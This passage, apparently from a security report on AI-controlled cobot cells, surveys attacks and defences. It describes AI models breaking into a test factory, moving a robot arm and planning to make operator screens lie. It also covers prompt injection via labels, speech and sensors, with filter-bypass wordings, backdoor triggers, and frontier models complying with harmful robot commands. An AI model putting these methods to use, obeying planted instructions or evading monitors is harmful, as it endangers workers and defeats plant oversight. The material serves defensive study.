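A cobot cell has more equipment between the plan and the movement than the vehicle does, and people work inside it. Nagaraja and colleagues' model has no PLC, safety controller, production system or remote access for vendors. Its closest equivalent to a maintenance document is a file with hidden instructions that a user can upload. The model includes an operator, but nobody who shares the robot's space. The additions in the next table are therefore inferences from how cobot cells work, and the paper does not test them.

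| Added entry point | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|
| PLC | Signal that a part is ready while the worker's hands are in the fixture, or change the order of steps |
| Safety controller | Raise the speed limit or disable a stop signal |
| Maintenance documents | Plant an instruction that an AI system reads when a technician asks a question |
| Production system | Falsify cycle records so that a higher speed looks harmless, or order the program for a heavier part |
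| Vendor remote access | Use a supplier's account to reach the PLC or robot controller directly |
| Worker | Persuade a technician, through a false summary or a phone call, to enter a dangerous value on the teach pendant |

Outside evidence supports some of these. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed a PLC's control logic over the network without triggering the intrusion detection system. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) cites a vulnerability record for a PLC from the sensor maker SICK, whose default credentials let someone disable safety features. The safety controller also depends on its sensors. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots, lists cameras, laser-based range sensors and light curtains among the devices that can trigger a stop when a person enters. If such a device fails to detect the person, the controller does not receive its signal to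 stop the robot.

The cell needs a third trust boundary, around the safety controller. Suppose a harmful request travels along the shortest chain and the agent writes a speed of 500 millimetres per second to the robot controller. If the safety controller enforces a limit of 250, it stops the arm, and the attacker has only halted production. If the installer left the limit at the arm's maximum, the arm runs at 500 beside the worker. If the agent's server can also write to the safety controller, the attacker can raise the limit before changing the speed.

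Separating the office network from the machines does not stop a planted line in a supplier's data sheet from affecting the robot, because a technician who believes the resulting advice enters the value on the teach pendant. False information can also pass from the robot to the worker. Nagaraja and colleagues warn of altered status messages that hide unsafe conditions from the operator. In the housing cell, a display that reads "stopped" while the arm is only waiting for a part could lead someone to reach into its path.

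### Suppliers and insiders

To keep their analysis manageable, Nagaraja and colleagues leave out tampering with the language model before delivery and attackers who already have privileged access, though both are realistic in a factory.

A tampered model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. Attackers create one by adding examples to the training data. Ma and colleagues describe GOBA, a backdoor attack on vision-language-action models that uses an ordinary physical object as the trigger. The model works normally until the object is in the robot's workspace, then carries out the attacker's chosen action. A plant's acceptance test would probably miss this because the testers wouldn't know which object to include. Other backdoors are placed in the worked examples that accompany a prompt, without changing the model. These could enter through the store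 of prompts and safety rules, which the threat model does include.

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* by Huang and colleagues associates complete knowledge of a system with malicious insiders or a full leak, and rates attacks that need such knowledge as the most powerful but least practical. This rating may understate how practical these attacks are in a factory, where maintenance technicians, system integrators and vendors' engineers need privileged access to do their jobs. Nagaraja and colleagues' threat list goes slightly beyond their stated limits. It includes someone who installs altered firmware during maintenance to change the safety limits, and a harmful skill that replaces a trusted one under the same name. But they don't trace how either threat would lead to a robot movement.

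An attack chain would be short for someone who can already change the robot program, because they would not need to manipulate a language model. The same is true for an outsider who finds a flaw in the controller, such as the vulnerabilities in Universal Robots' products that *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* cites.

### Spread from one robot to others

The threat model also covers only one robot. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology simulated teams of robots that each have a language model and coordinate by messaging one another. The robots patrolled assigned zones in a warehouse, worked in a hospital with private areas, or escorted hazardous cargo. The attacker could talk to only one robot and knew nothing about the inner workings of its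 model.

Once that robot accepted a harmful instruction, it passed the instruction on as part of normal coordination. Of the 832 unsafe events recorded, the first robot triggered 320 directly, and messages that other robots forwarded triggered the other 512 (61.5%). In 368 events (44.2%), the instruction had spread over at least three hops.

A model that refuses harmful requests does not necessarily prevent this. GPT-5.1, included as the frontier reference, scored a perfect 100 for resisting policy violations in the warehouse test. Its team of agents still scored 0.62 for spread, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to indirect transmission. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a far older model, scored 0.69.

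The follow-up study, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), offers the explanation that a robot may refuse an instruction from outside and then accept the same content as a progress report from another robot. The study compared ways of organising a team. Six walking robots and three drones patrolled a simulated warehouse. In one arrangement, a central planner proposed a plan and the robots settled the details among themselves. In the other, the robots reported to the planner, which revised the plan and assigned the tasks. With the model Qwen3 and safety rules in the prompts, an outside attacker caused an average of 8.8 out of nine possible violations in the first arrangement and 0.6 in the second. The other two models showed the same pattern. Teams with no central planner did worst on average, but they had different tasks, so that comparison is weaker.

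The researchers also tested a gate that labels unverified claims before another robot or the planner uses them. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the share of cases with a violation fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. The gate helped least in the warehouse patrol when the attacker controlled a robot inside the team and the robots settled details among themselves. In that setup, the share fell only from 66.7% to 54.2%.

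Few cobots communicate in natural language. They usually coordinate through a PLC with fixed signals such as "part ready", which can be false but cannot contain a new instruction. The results apply to plants that replace those signals with agents that negotiate in natural language. They come mainly from simulation, and the researchers have yet to test larger teams of real robots. Research on agents in general has a similar gap. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined in detail 22 that had public code or data. Most of the experiments attacked single agents, and fewer covered groups of agents or the interaction between agents and people. The attack paths through the worker and between agents in a cobot cell are therefore among those with the least evidence.

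### The model, the machine or the combination

Researchers disagree about where these failures originate. Some focus on prompt injection and jailbreaks of the language model, while others focus on the robot's sensors, control loops, motors and timing. Ma and colleagues argue that many failures come from a mismatch between the model's reasoning and the robot's physical actions, rather than from either alone.

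A plan that makes sense in words can still be physically unsafe. A robot asked to grasp a fragile glass quickly may interpret the request correctly but accelerate so hard that the glass slips or breaks. A movement that is harmless in one position can be dangerous in another. Small errors in perception grow as they pass through planning and control, and steps that are safe individually can add up to a hazard.

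Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to information lost between the layers. The language model selects the goal g that best fits the instruction, the planner finds the lowest-cost path τ for that goal, and the controller chooses the motor inputs u that follow the path most closely. Each choice can be optimal by its own measure, yet the movement may be unsafe because the controller receives the path without the reasons behind the goal. The planner and controller also rely on an estimate of the robot's state, which may be wrong.

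The speed change in the housing cell gives this argument some support, since the agent and the arm could both work correctly and the worker could still get hurt. But a sceptic could fairly blame the lack of a machine safeguard, in this case a monitored speed limit.

A change of grip is harder for the sceptic to dismiss. Suppose the agent turns the housing so that its sharp edge faces the worker. Speed and force stay within their limits, so the safety controller does not stop the arm, but the edge concentrates the force on a much smaller area of skin. The language model has no basis for rejecting the grip without information about how the part's shape affects the permitted force. The fault here does lie in the combination of the two systems, although an engineer could fix it in either one, by giving the model that information or by lowering the controller's force limit.

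Ma and colleagues' survey collects published attacks and test failures rather than counting accidents, so it does not show how common such cases are. It cites an analysis that found ten vulnerabilities in the wireless, software, cloud and hardware components of the Unitree Go2, a commercial walking robot, so some failures need no subtle mismatch. Huang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the planner, which lacks an inherent understanding of physical context. They call this the "embodiment gap".

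The disagreement affects what a plant should test. Prompt injection tests show whether the language model resists a harmful instruction, and a stop test shows whether the arm stays within its limits. Neither would reveal the sharp edge, so someone has to run the whole cell with the real part and repeat the risk assessment when an agent changes how the robot handles that part.

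## A flaw in a robot controller, and AI models that broke into a test factory

Some attacks reach a robot arm without deceiving an AI model. In May 2026 Universal Robots, the maker of the UR10e in the Silverline inspection cell, warned customers about a flaw in its controller software that allowed such an attack. In October the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported that AI models had broken into a test factory and moved a robot arm there. Both cases matter for a plant's own AI agents, although neither involved one, because an agent that starts robot programs needs much of the access that these attackers would have to gain.

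### The flaw in PolyScope 5

PolyScope 5 is the software that runs Universal Robots' arms and draws the screens on the teach pendant. Its Dashboard Server lets another computer on the network load, start and stop robot programs. A plant might use this to let its production system start a job without anyone walking over to the pendant.

Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), named after the flaw's number in the public vulnerability catalogue, describes the flaw as an operating system command injection. The Dashboard Server passed text from the network to the controller's operating system without neutralising characters that have a special meaning there. An attacker could therefore send text that the operating system ran as a command, without needing a password.

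This flaw, which PolyScope 5.25.1 fixes, resembles prompt injection but is much easier to repair. An operating system, unlike a language model, has exact rules for what counts as a command, so programmers can write checks that apply those rules.

The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 9.3 on version 4.0. CVSS rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage this does to the affected computer. An attacker can exploit this flaw over the network, without an account or a user's help, and can then read data, change it or disable the controller. Neither score measures the danger to people, so the scores are the same whether the robot arm is behind a fence or next to a worker's hands.

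A remote attack is possible only if somebody has switched on the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach its network port. Universal Robots points out that its arms are not meant to be accessed directly from the internet and that a company firewall typically prevents this. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who discovered the flaw, is less reassured. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she explains that customers use the control box's network port to send data to a central system, operate other equipment or control the arm remotely. The networks behind the firewall are often flat, with nothing separating one group of devices from another, so an infected laptop in the packing area may be able to reach an arm on the assembly line.

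Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey of industrial security by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. In the survey, 24% of respondents reported removable media as an entry point for attackers, up from 15%. This category includes engineering laptops and suppliers' USB drives. Devices reachable from the internet were a more common entry point, at 44%. These figures cover all kinds of industrial equipment, not robots in particular.

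Mens considers full control of one cobot the least severe outcome, though even that may endanger people. At worst, she warns, an attacker could take over a whole fleet and the equipment attached to it. The CVSS 4.0 rating in CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), the US government's notice about the flaw, assumes no effect on other systems. That assumption fits a single cobot on its own cable better than the flat networks Mens describes.

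CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published the notice on 14 May, but it classed the attack as automatable, so an attacker could try it on many arms with little extra work. A plant that doesn't record the traffic to its robot controllers might also miss an attack and so not report it.

If a plant must wait for a planned stoppage to install the update, Universal Robots recommends putting the arm behind a firewall, letting only trusted computers connect, and switching off the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it. A cell cannot switch off the Dashboard Server if its production system uses it to start jobs. That production system must also stay on the list of trusted computers, so an intruder who controls it can still reach the flaw.

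A 2018 US government advisory had already described hard-coded passwords in Universal Robots' controllers and a network interface that ran robot programs without checking who had sent them. A 2020 vulnerability record described the Dashboard Server itself as lacking authentication. This let an outsider use the service's own functions, such as starting and stopping programs, whereas the 2026 flaw gave access to the underlying operating system.

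### Control of the computer and control of the arm

The control box's application software runs on what Mens calls a general-purpose Linux computer, with network and serial connections to other equipment. Someone who controls that computer could copy or alter the robot program, start the arm, show false information on the pendant and send messages to other machines. Whether they could also make the arm exceed its speed limit depends on where the safety functions run and what can change their settings. Universal Robots' advisory rates the potential damage to the controller as high but does not discuss the safety functions.

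The table lists the possibilities for the housing cell, assuming a safety limit of 250 millimetres per second. It is based on the general design of such cells, not on a test of a Universal Robots arm.

| Arrangement | What an intruder on the Linux computer could do | What would still protect the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety hardware that accepts no settings from the Linux computer | Start the arm at the wrong moment, change its path or grip, halt production | Speed and force limits, emergency stop |
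| Separate safety hardware that takes its settings from the Linux computer | All of this, and try to raise the limits | A directly wired emergency stop, and the checks on new settings if they hold |
| Safety functions on the Linux computer itself | All of this, and switch the functions off | Only devices outside the controller, such as a switch that cuts power to the motors |

The last arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the reliability that safety functions need. The second deserves the most attention. Technicians usually set an arm's limits on the teach pendant, so the values have to get from the pendant's software to the safety hardware. A password stops unauthorized colleagues from changing the limits, but it may not stop an intruder who controls the computer on which the technician types it.

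A checksum of the safety settings would reveal a change if the engineer reads it from a display the intruder does not control. A technician can also test the speed limit directly, with nobody in the cell, by running a program that commands 300 millimetres per second and confirming that the safety controller stops the arm. This test shows that the limit works, but not that an intruder cannot change it.

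The worker could be hurt even in the first arrangement. If an intruder started the arm while the worker was pressing in a seal, the arm would stay below 250 millimetres per second and yield on contact, so the outcome would depend on whether the risk assessment covered a hand trapped against the fixture. The gripper's fingers are also a risk, since the arm's force limit may not apply to them.

### Booz Allen's test factory

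An intruder still has to get onto the network, find the arm and learn how to operate it. In an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, Booz Allen tested whether AI models could do these things. It published its findings on 6 October 2026.

The laboratory imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices in corporate, intermediate and production zones. These included PLCs, operator displays, sensors, a motor and its drive, and a robot arm. The laboratory also had a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) platform, the software operators use to monitor and control a whole plant.

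Booz Allen used two frontier models from leading suppliers and declined to name them. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the operators told the models only the boundaries of the subnets (sections of the network). InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the same tests, adds that the models received general directions. According to both reports, the models had no source code, no engineering documents and no instruction in industrial systems. The models needed a person's approval before each exploit and each action with a physical effect, and they had to flag risks to safety-critical equipment.

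The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and moved into the systems that run production. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The housing cell would make about 24 housings in that time. A plant whose security staff work office hours, or have to call a supplier before disconnecting anything, would probably respond too late.

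The models used mostly unremarkable methods, relying on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models saved time because a single run combined research, programming and troubleshooting that had previously taken several specialists days.

In one episode, a model followed its safety rule while developing an attack. A protective relay, a device that trips a circuit breaker when it senses an electrical fault, was repeating an unanswered request every second. The model flagged the relay as safety-critical, as instructed, but also worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was calling. This could have let the model listen in and, under the right conditions, take control.

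In the robot test, a model took minutes to find the arm's programming interface, obtain administrator rights, map the arm's protection zones and movement limits, and carry out a controlled movement. InfoCom describes the model as mapping the limits, not changing them, and a person had approved the movement. The test shows that an AI intruder can move an arm, but not that it could override the arm's safety functions, a question the PolyScope flaw also raises.

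### What slowed the models down

Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers delayed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, the model could not start the motor remotely because a setting reserved control of it for people at the machine. In many other cases, the models switched methods or found another route.

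The local control setting offers modest protection, but it does not need to detect an attack to work. It rejects every remote start, including legitimate ones, until somebody changes it. A plant could use such a setting while a worker changes a gripper or clears a jam, but could not leave it on in a cell where software is supposed to start the arm.

The models became harder to detect as they got deeper into the factory and used the devices' own protocols and connections that the equipment already trusted. A start command sent through the usual gateway looks like any other start command. Booz Allen therefore recommends monitoring changes to controllers, along with stricter segmentation and an end to default passwords. It also advises plants to keep tested backups of controller programs and to practise restoring them.

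### False information on the operator's screen

The test of the SCADA platform produced the clearest case of tampering with what operators see. A model first edited the wrong version of the operator display and detected that nothing had changed in the control room. It then found the version the operators were using, edited it, and took over their whole screen.

The same model found that one SCADA gateway, a server that carries data between the operators' software and the machines, had live connections to 14 OT devices and was already logged in to all of them. These included every PLC the model had identified, so anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all of those controllers. The model wrote that it could send them real commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie".

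Nobody tested that last step. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, rightly treats it as a capability the model inferred, not as evidence that false measurements deceived an operator. A screen full of foreign content reveals the attack, and an operator who sees it can press the emergency stop. To show a believable false reading instead, the attacker must know what the process normally looks like and keep the reading consistent with everything else the operator can see and hear.

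False readings are harder to keep consistent in a cobot cell than in a distant control room, because the worker can see whether the arm is moving. But the worker cannot see other values, such as the configured speed limit, the force used to insert a seal, or the result of an inspection. If an attacker falsifies only these and leaves the arm's visible behaviour alone, the worker has little reason to suspect anything.

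Saboteurs have already used methods this subtle. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, sabotage software with core components from 2005. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations and never touched machinery. In some cases it did this only under conditions that occur in nuclear weapon design, and the engineers saw no sign of a fault. An AI agent that simulates a higher arm speed before applying it would depend on similar results, and would be no better able than those engineers to notice that they were wrong.

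False records can also do damage after the plant has removed the intruder. If someone may have altered the seal-pressing forces in the production database, the plant could no longer prove that the housings are sound and might have to hold back the batch, even if nothing is wrong with them. Eurasia Review proposes independent measurements of production for this reason. In the housing cell, a force gauge could keep its own record without sending its readings through the gateway. The worker needs something similar, such as a lamp wired to the safety controller that shows whether the arm can move.

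### How much the tests prove

The human approvals make it uncertain how the models would have performed without them. The approvals kept the laboratory safe, and a criminal would leave them out, so they do not show that a real attack would be slower. But the people who gave approval may also have caught mistakes that would have broken equipment or alerted defenders.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies some of the missing evidence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI had hardened, with no planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of their target on their own in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that assessments of this threat can quickly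 become outdated.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI's result is still good evidence that current models can carry out a difficult intrusion unaided. But the network had no industrial equipment, so the evidence that models can operate machinery after breaking in comes from Booz Allen.

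An experiment at the security company Forescout went less smoothly. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that researchers used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one PLC model to another. They succeeded after eight and a half hours and about $536 in model fees, but had to steer Claude away from false leads and supply details about the device's software. Much of the difference is probably because Forescout needed code that exploited a memory error in a particular device, whereas Booz Allen's models could often log in with a default password and use the manufacturer's own commands. Forescout also used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

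Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the company's security services and more than 500 completed OT assessments. The company also designed the test factory and chose the objectives. It calls the results preliminary. They would be much more convincing if another laboratory repeated the test with named models.

A real intrusion fits the pattern. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies. Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated the part of the campaign aimed at a water utility. *AI in the Breach*, its report, describes how Claude identified a server as a gateway towards industrial equipment without any briefing on such systems, then picked out the server's single-password login as a promising way in. Investigators found no evidence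 that the attacker reached the control systems.

Attackers have often found it easier to reach a machine than to work out how to damage it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced open two sets of refrigeration valves, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. This required some understanding of refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, lacked a finished component for operating the equipment. Help Net Security attributes the rarity of physical damage largely to attackers' lack of knowledge about industrial processes. AI models could supply some of that knowledge, as Booz Allen's models did when they identified the purpose of a relay without being told.

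### What a hijacked agent would already have

An AI agent assigned to start programs and adjust speeds in the housing cell would run on a server inside the plant, with an account on the robot controller and a description of each command it can send. Someone who hijacked the agent, perhaps through an instruction hidden in a supplier's data sheet, would immediately gain the access and command descriptions that Booz Allen's models had to obtain for themselves.

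Neither Booz Allen nor Universal Robots examined a hijacked agent, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from what an agent needs to do its job.

| What an attacker needs | AI intruder in Booz Allen's tests | Hijacked agent in the housing cell |
|---|---|---|
| A place on the network | Broke through the perimeter and crossed zones | Runs inside the plant |
| Knowledge of the equipment | Mapped it from the subnet boundaries | Has tool descriptions and cycle records |
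| Permission to send commands | Used default passwords and existing connections | Has its own account |
| Commands that attract no attention | Used the devices' own protocols | Sends such commands every day |
| A way past the remaining obstacles | Had to deal with firewalls, local settings and human approval | Depends on the model's compliance, the limits of its tools and any approval step |

The comparison may overstate the danger of the hijacked agent. Booz Allen's intruder gained administrator rights on the arm. If an agent has one tool, which accepts only speeds up to 250 millimetres per second, a hijacker can do very little, even when the language model follows every planted instruction. The danger therefore depends largely on what the plant allows the agent to do. A broad account, which saves the installer time, could give the hijacker nearly all the access the intruder had.

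The PolyScope flaw shows why an agent's form of access matters. An agent that starts programs through the Dashboard Server needs that service to be on and reachable, which are also the two conditions for exploiting the flaw. If the agent can only pick a program from a fixed list, a hijacker cannot use it to send the harmful text. But if it can write and run its own code on the server, a hijacker could use it to attack an unpatched controller from a computer on the controller's list of trusted machines.

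A gateway like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory would extend the agent's access further. An installer might connect the agent to the gateway because it has all the cycle records. If the gateway also accepts commands from the agent, the agent may be able to write to 14 devices in two cells when it only needs to read the records of one.

Many plants do not know whether they have made such a connection. In the SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through the cloud, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. The AI supplier, the cloud host and the automation vendor each know their own part, but Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, found that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands. A plant can find out during a stoppage, with the cells empty and the motors' power off, by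 trying a harmless write from the agent's account to every controller and recording which ones accept it.

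## False instructions through cameras, microphones and range sensors

A false instruction can also reach an agent from inside the cell, for example through a label in front of a camera or a voice near a microphone. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed against a simulated TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot that follows a language model's decisions.

### From sensor reading to prompt

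The language model in this system receives only text, so other programs convert the sensor data to text. One reads any writing in the camera image, and another, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, transcribes sound. Both send their text to the language model through ROS 2, the messaging software that also connects the programs in the Silverline cell. The model outputs one of a few permitted actions, such as driving to zone A or zone B, and a conventional program converts that action into wheel speeds.

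The range sensor uses a laser to measure 360 distances around the robot. A program sorts them into eight sectors, keeps the shortest distance in each, and writes a short description of which sectors are clear and which have something close. This description goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model its job. Text from the camera or microphone goes into the user's message, which usually has less authority than the system prompt.

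### Five models and three wordings

The correct destination was always zone A. In the attacks, the text also included an order to go to zone B, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove there. Dorzhiev worded the attack in three ways. A plain override told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A fake system message put the new order on a separate line, as if the robot's own software had issued it. A fake template surrounded the order with markers like those some models use to separate instructions from other text. Dorzhiev tested each wording 100 times on each model.

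| Model | Plain override | Fake system message | Fake template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen never followed the plain override but always followed the disguised versions. Dorzhiev suspects that their training made them resistant to the stock phrases of known attacks and little else, but did not test this. The large Llama model did worse than the small one, so a plant cannot assume that a bigger model is safer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training because it included only one model of each size, and the models came from several developers.

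Five runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate reliably. The fake template appeared to work on DeepSeek every time in a sample of five runs, but its success rate over 100 runs was 61%. An attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times in a row in about one test out of twenty, so a plant learns little from five failed attempts. The 61% is slightly low because Dorzhiev counted as failures the 15 runs in which DeepSeek took more than eight seconds to answer. Among the other 85, the rate is 72%.

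The design makes the attack easier than it would be in many factories. This robot takes its orders from the labels it reads, so the genuine order and the false one arrive in the same message, and the model has little basis for distinguishing them. A label that gave only zone B as the destination could presumably have sent the robot there. In the housing cell, the task would come from the production manager and the camera would only show the parts, so a false label would have to override the manager's order.

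### Spoken orders and false distances

For the speech test, Dorzhiev had a computer voice read each attack aloud once, transcribed the recording once with Whisper, and gave the transcript to DeepSeek 30 times. The plain override and the fake system message worked every time. The fake template worked 29 times, and the remaining run timed out. Whisper had garbled the template's markers so badly that the transcript had a word error rate of 92%, but the order to go to zone B was still recognisable. Clean computer speech is easy to transcribe, so the result may not hold next to a running compressor.

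The range-sensor test also used only DeepSeek, with 30 runs for each of three false scans, and all 90 attacks succeeded. When the scan showed an obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, the robot turned left. When it showed obstacles on all sides, the robot stopped. It also stopped when the scan showed obstacles everywhere except straight ahead, although it could have driven forward.

Dorzhiev, who calls the attack "context poisoning", expected the 100% result because the controller does not compare the scan with another sensor or with earlier readings. A false distance contains no instruction, and a conventional program that trusted the same readings would probably have turned or stopped as well.

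The false scans also produced only cautious actions. Hiding a real obstacle would be more dangerous to a worker, but Dorzhiev did not report such an attack. The baseline runs suggest that it might work, because they also used invented readings, with 3.5 metres of free space in every direction, and the robot drove forward.

### A filter with a gap before its judge

Dorzhiev also built a filter for text from the camera and microphone. It first checks each message against fixed rules for suspicious words and patterns. If a message names both zones, the filter blocks it at once. It sends other suspicious messages to a judge, a separate language model that classifies them as safe or malicious, and blocks them if the judge returns no answer. Messages that match no rule go straight to the robot's model.

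In a small test, the filter stopped all the known attack patterns and let through all 20 harmless commands. Each harmless command named only one zone. A similar rule might block an ordinary factory order to move a part from one tray to another, because that order names two places.

Dorzhiev then disguised the attack in 19 ways and tried each version 30 times. The robot followed the false order in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%. All 58 came from two versions. One used a verb that was missing from the list of suspicious words and worked in all 30 trials. The other broke up the words with hyphens and worked in 28. Both got past the rules, so they never reached the judge. Three more versions also got past the rules, but the robot's model did not carry out the order.

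The 10.2% is an average over the disguises Dorzhiev chose. An attacker who had found the missing verb would succeed every time by reusing it. One possible defence is to send every message to the judge, which rejected all five versions that reached it. This would delay each command, and an attacker might also fool the judge, since it is a language model. Dorzhiev also proposes comparing each message's meaning with that of known attacks. Neither check would affect the false distances, which reach the system prompt without passing through the filter.

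### What carries over to a cobot

An attacker who can send false distances in this system could also bypass the language model and drive the robot by sending it wheel speeds, because Dorzhiev, like many builders, left ROS 2's optional authentication off.

Dorzhiev concedes this but replies that an attack through the sensors is harder to detect. A monitor that permits only movements the model has approved would let the robot turn, because the model approved it. The logs would show an obstacle followed by a sensible reaction, and an investigator might conclude that the sensor was faulty.

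The reply is reasonable, but it matters less in a cell whose safety scanner is wired directly to the safety controller. False distances sent to the language model would not change the controller's own readings, so the arm would still stop for a person. The danger is greater where software that helps stop the arm, such as the Pohang cell's neural network, relies on distances that an attacker could falsify.

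Authentication would stop an outsider from sending false distance readings, but it would not stop attacks that use a printed label or a voice, because these enter through a genuine sensor. Those attacks are therefore more relevant to a well-configured cobot cell.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested printed notes in a setting much closer to such a cell. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and placed a note below the baskets. Each model received a photograph and a separate command from the operator, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan, but the arm never moved. Across 20 different notes, the attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

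Notes worded as system, operator or safety notices worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80% of trials, depending on the command, while notes worded like ordinary workplace labels never worked. Gemini followed the notes more often when the command was more detailed, in 41.2% of trials when it spelled out the sorting rule compared with 21.3% when it named only the destination, apparently because a note could then be worded as a change to the rule.

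In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, which the model had read and treated as a valid order. Instructing the models to ignore writing in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Covering all text in the image first reduced the rate to zero for all three, but a cell that needs to read part numbers from the image cannot do this. It could read the numbers with a separate barcode reader instead and cover the text in the model's images.

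An attacker can also use software to search for wording that makes a misleading sign more effective than a plain note. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) did this in *CHAI* and tested the signs on a real robotic vehicle and on drone and driving systems. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports a success rate above 87% for CHAI in real-world robot experiments.

### False alarms

A false spoken warning can also stop a robot. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety phrases into the speech transcripts of a simulated household robot. Without a defence, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45 to 84% of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it. Three different phrases in a row raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash to 98.3%. Different warnings worked better than the same one repeated, perhaps because the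 models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency.

All the defences had drawbacks. An instruction to distrust all audio from the microphone reduced stops from an average of 68% to 12%, but the models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL mostly kept its robot running but spent its turns acknowledging the alarms instead of working. If the emergency stop is independent of the language model, a plant can make the model distrust voices and workers can still stop the arm.

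One false message can also affect two robots if the same model plans for both. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated two kitchen robots whose observations went into a single prompt. Harmful text in the first robot's observations led the second to take harmful actions in all five runs, although the second robot's own observations were clean. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. The researchers attribute this to the order of the robots in the prompt, though a language model normally reads the whole prompt before it begins to answer. Five runs with GPT-4o-mini are too few to establish whether the order was the cause. Sending the model a separate request for each robot reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

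### Current models

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small, and newer ones resist planted instructions fairly well in office software. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), standard attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% with Claude Opus 5 and none with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Attacks aimed at a wrong result close to the user's real task succeeded more often. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 13.7% of cases on the first attempt and 32.4% within three attempts.

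Results for robot control look much worse. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra control a simulated arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent looks at camera images, writes its own control programs and can read email and files. Planted instructions succeeded in nine or ten of the 11 tasks (82 to 91%), depending on the model. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded run.

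In one task, an email gave a false limit for one of the arm's joints to make the agent change the configured limit from 320 to 40 degrees. Sun and Zhang counted such an attack as successful once the agent saved the new value, because every later job would then use it. Part of the gap between their results and those for office software may arise because such requests seem plausible. A request to change a joint limit looks like routine maintenance, as would a speed change from 250 to 500 millimetres per second in the housing cell.

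The planted instructions arrived in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of driver software, and none came through a camera or microphone. Sun and Zhang's five runs on a real robot arm included no planted instructions. The experiment is strong evidence that frontier models will act on false text while controlling a robot, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a note left on the workbench in view of a camera.

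The same models also do harmful things when asked directly. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models harmful instructions, first as text requests and then with control of a simulated two-armed robot. Refusals fell from 73% to between 18 and 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse in any of its trials on a physical robot.

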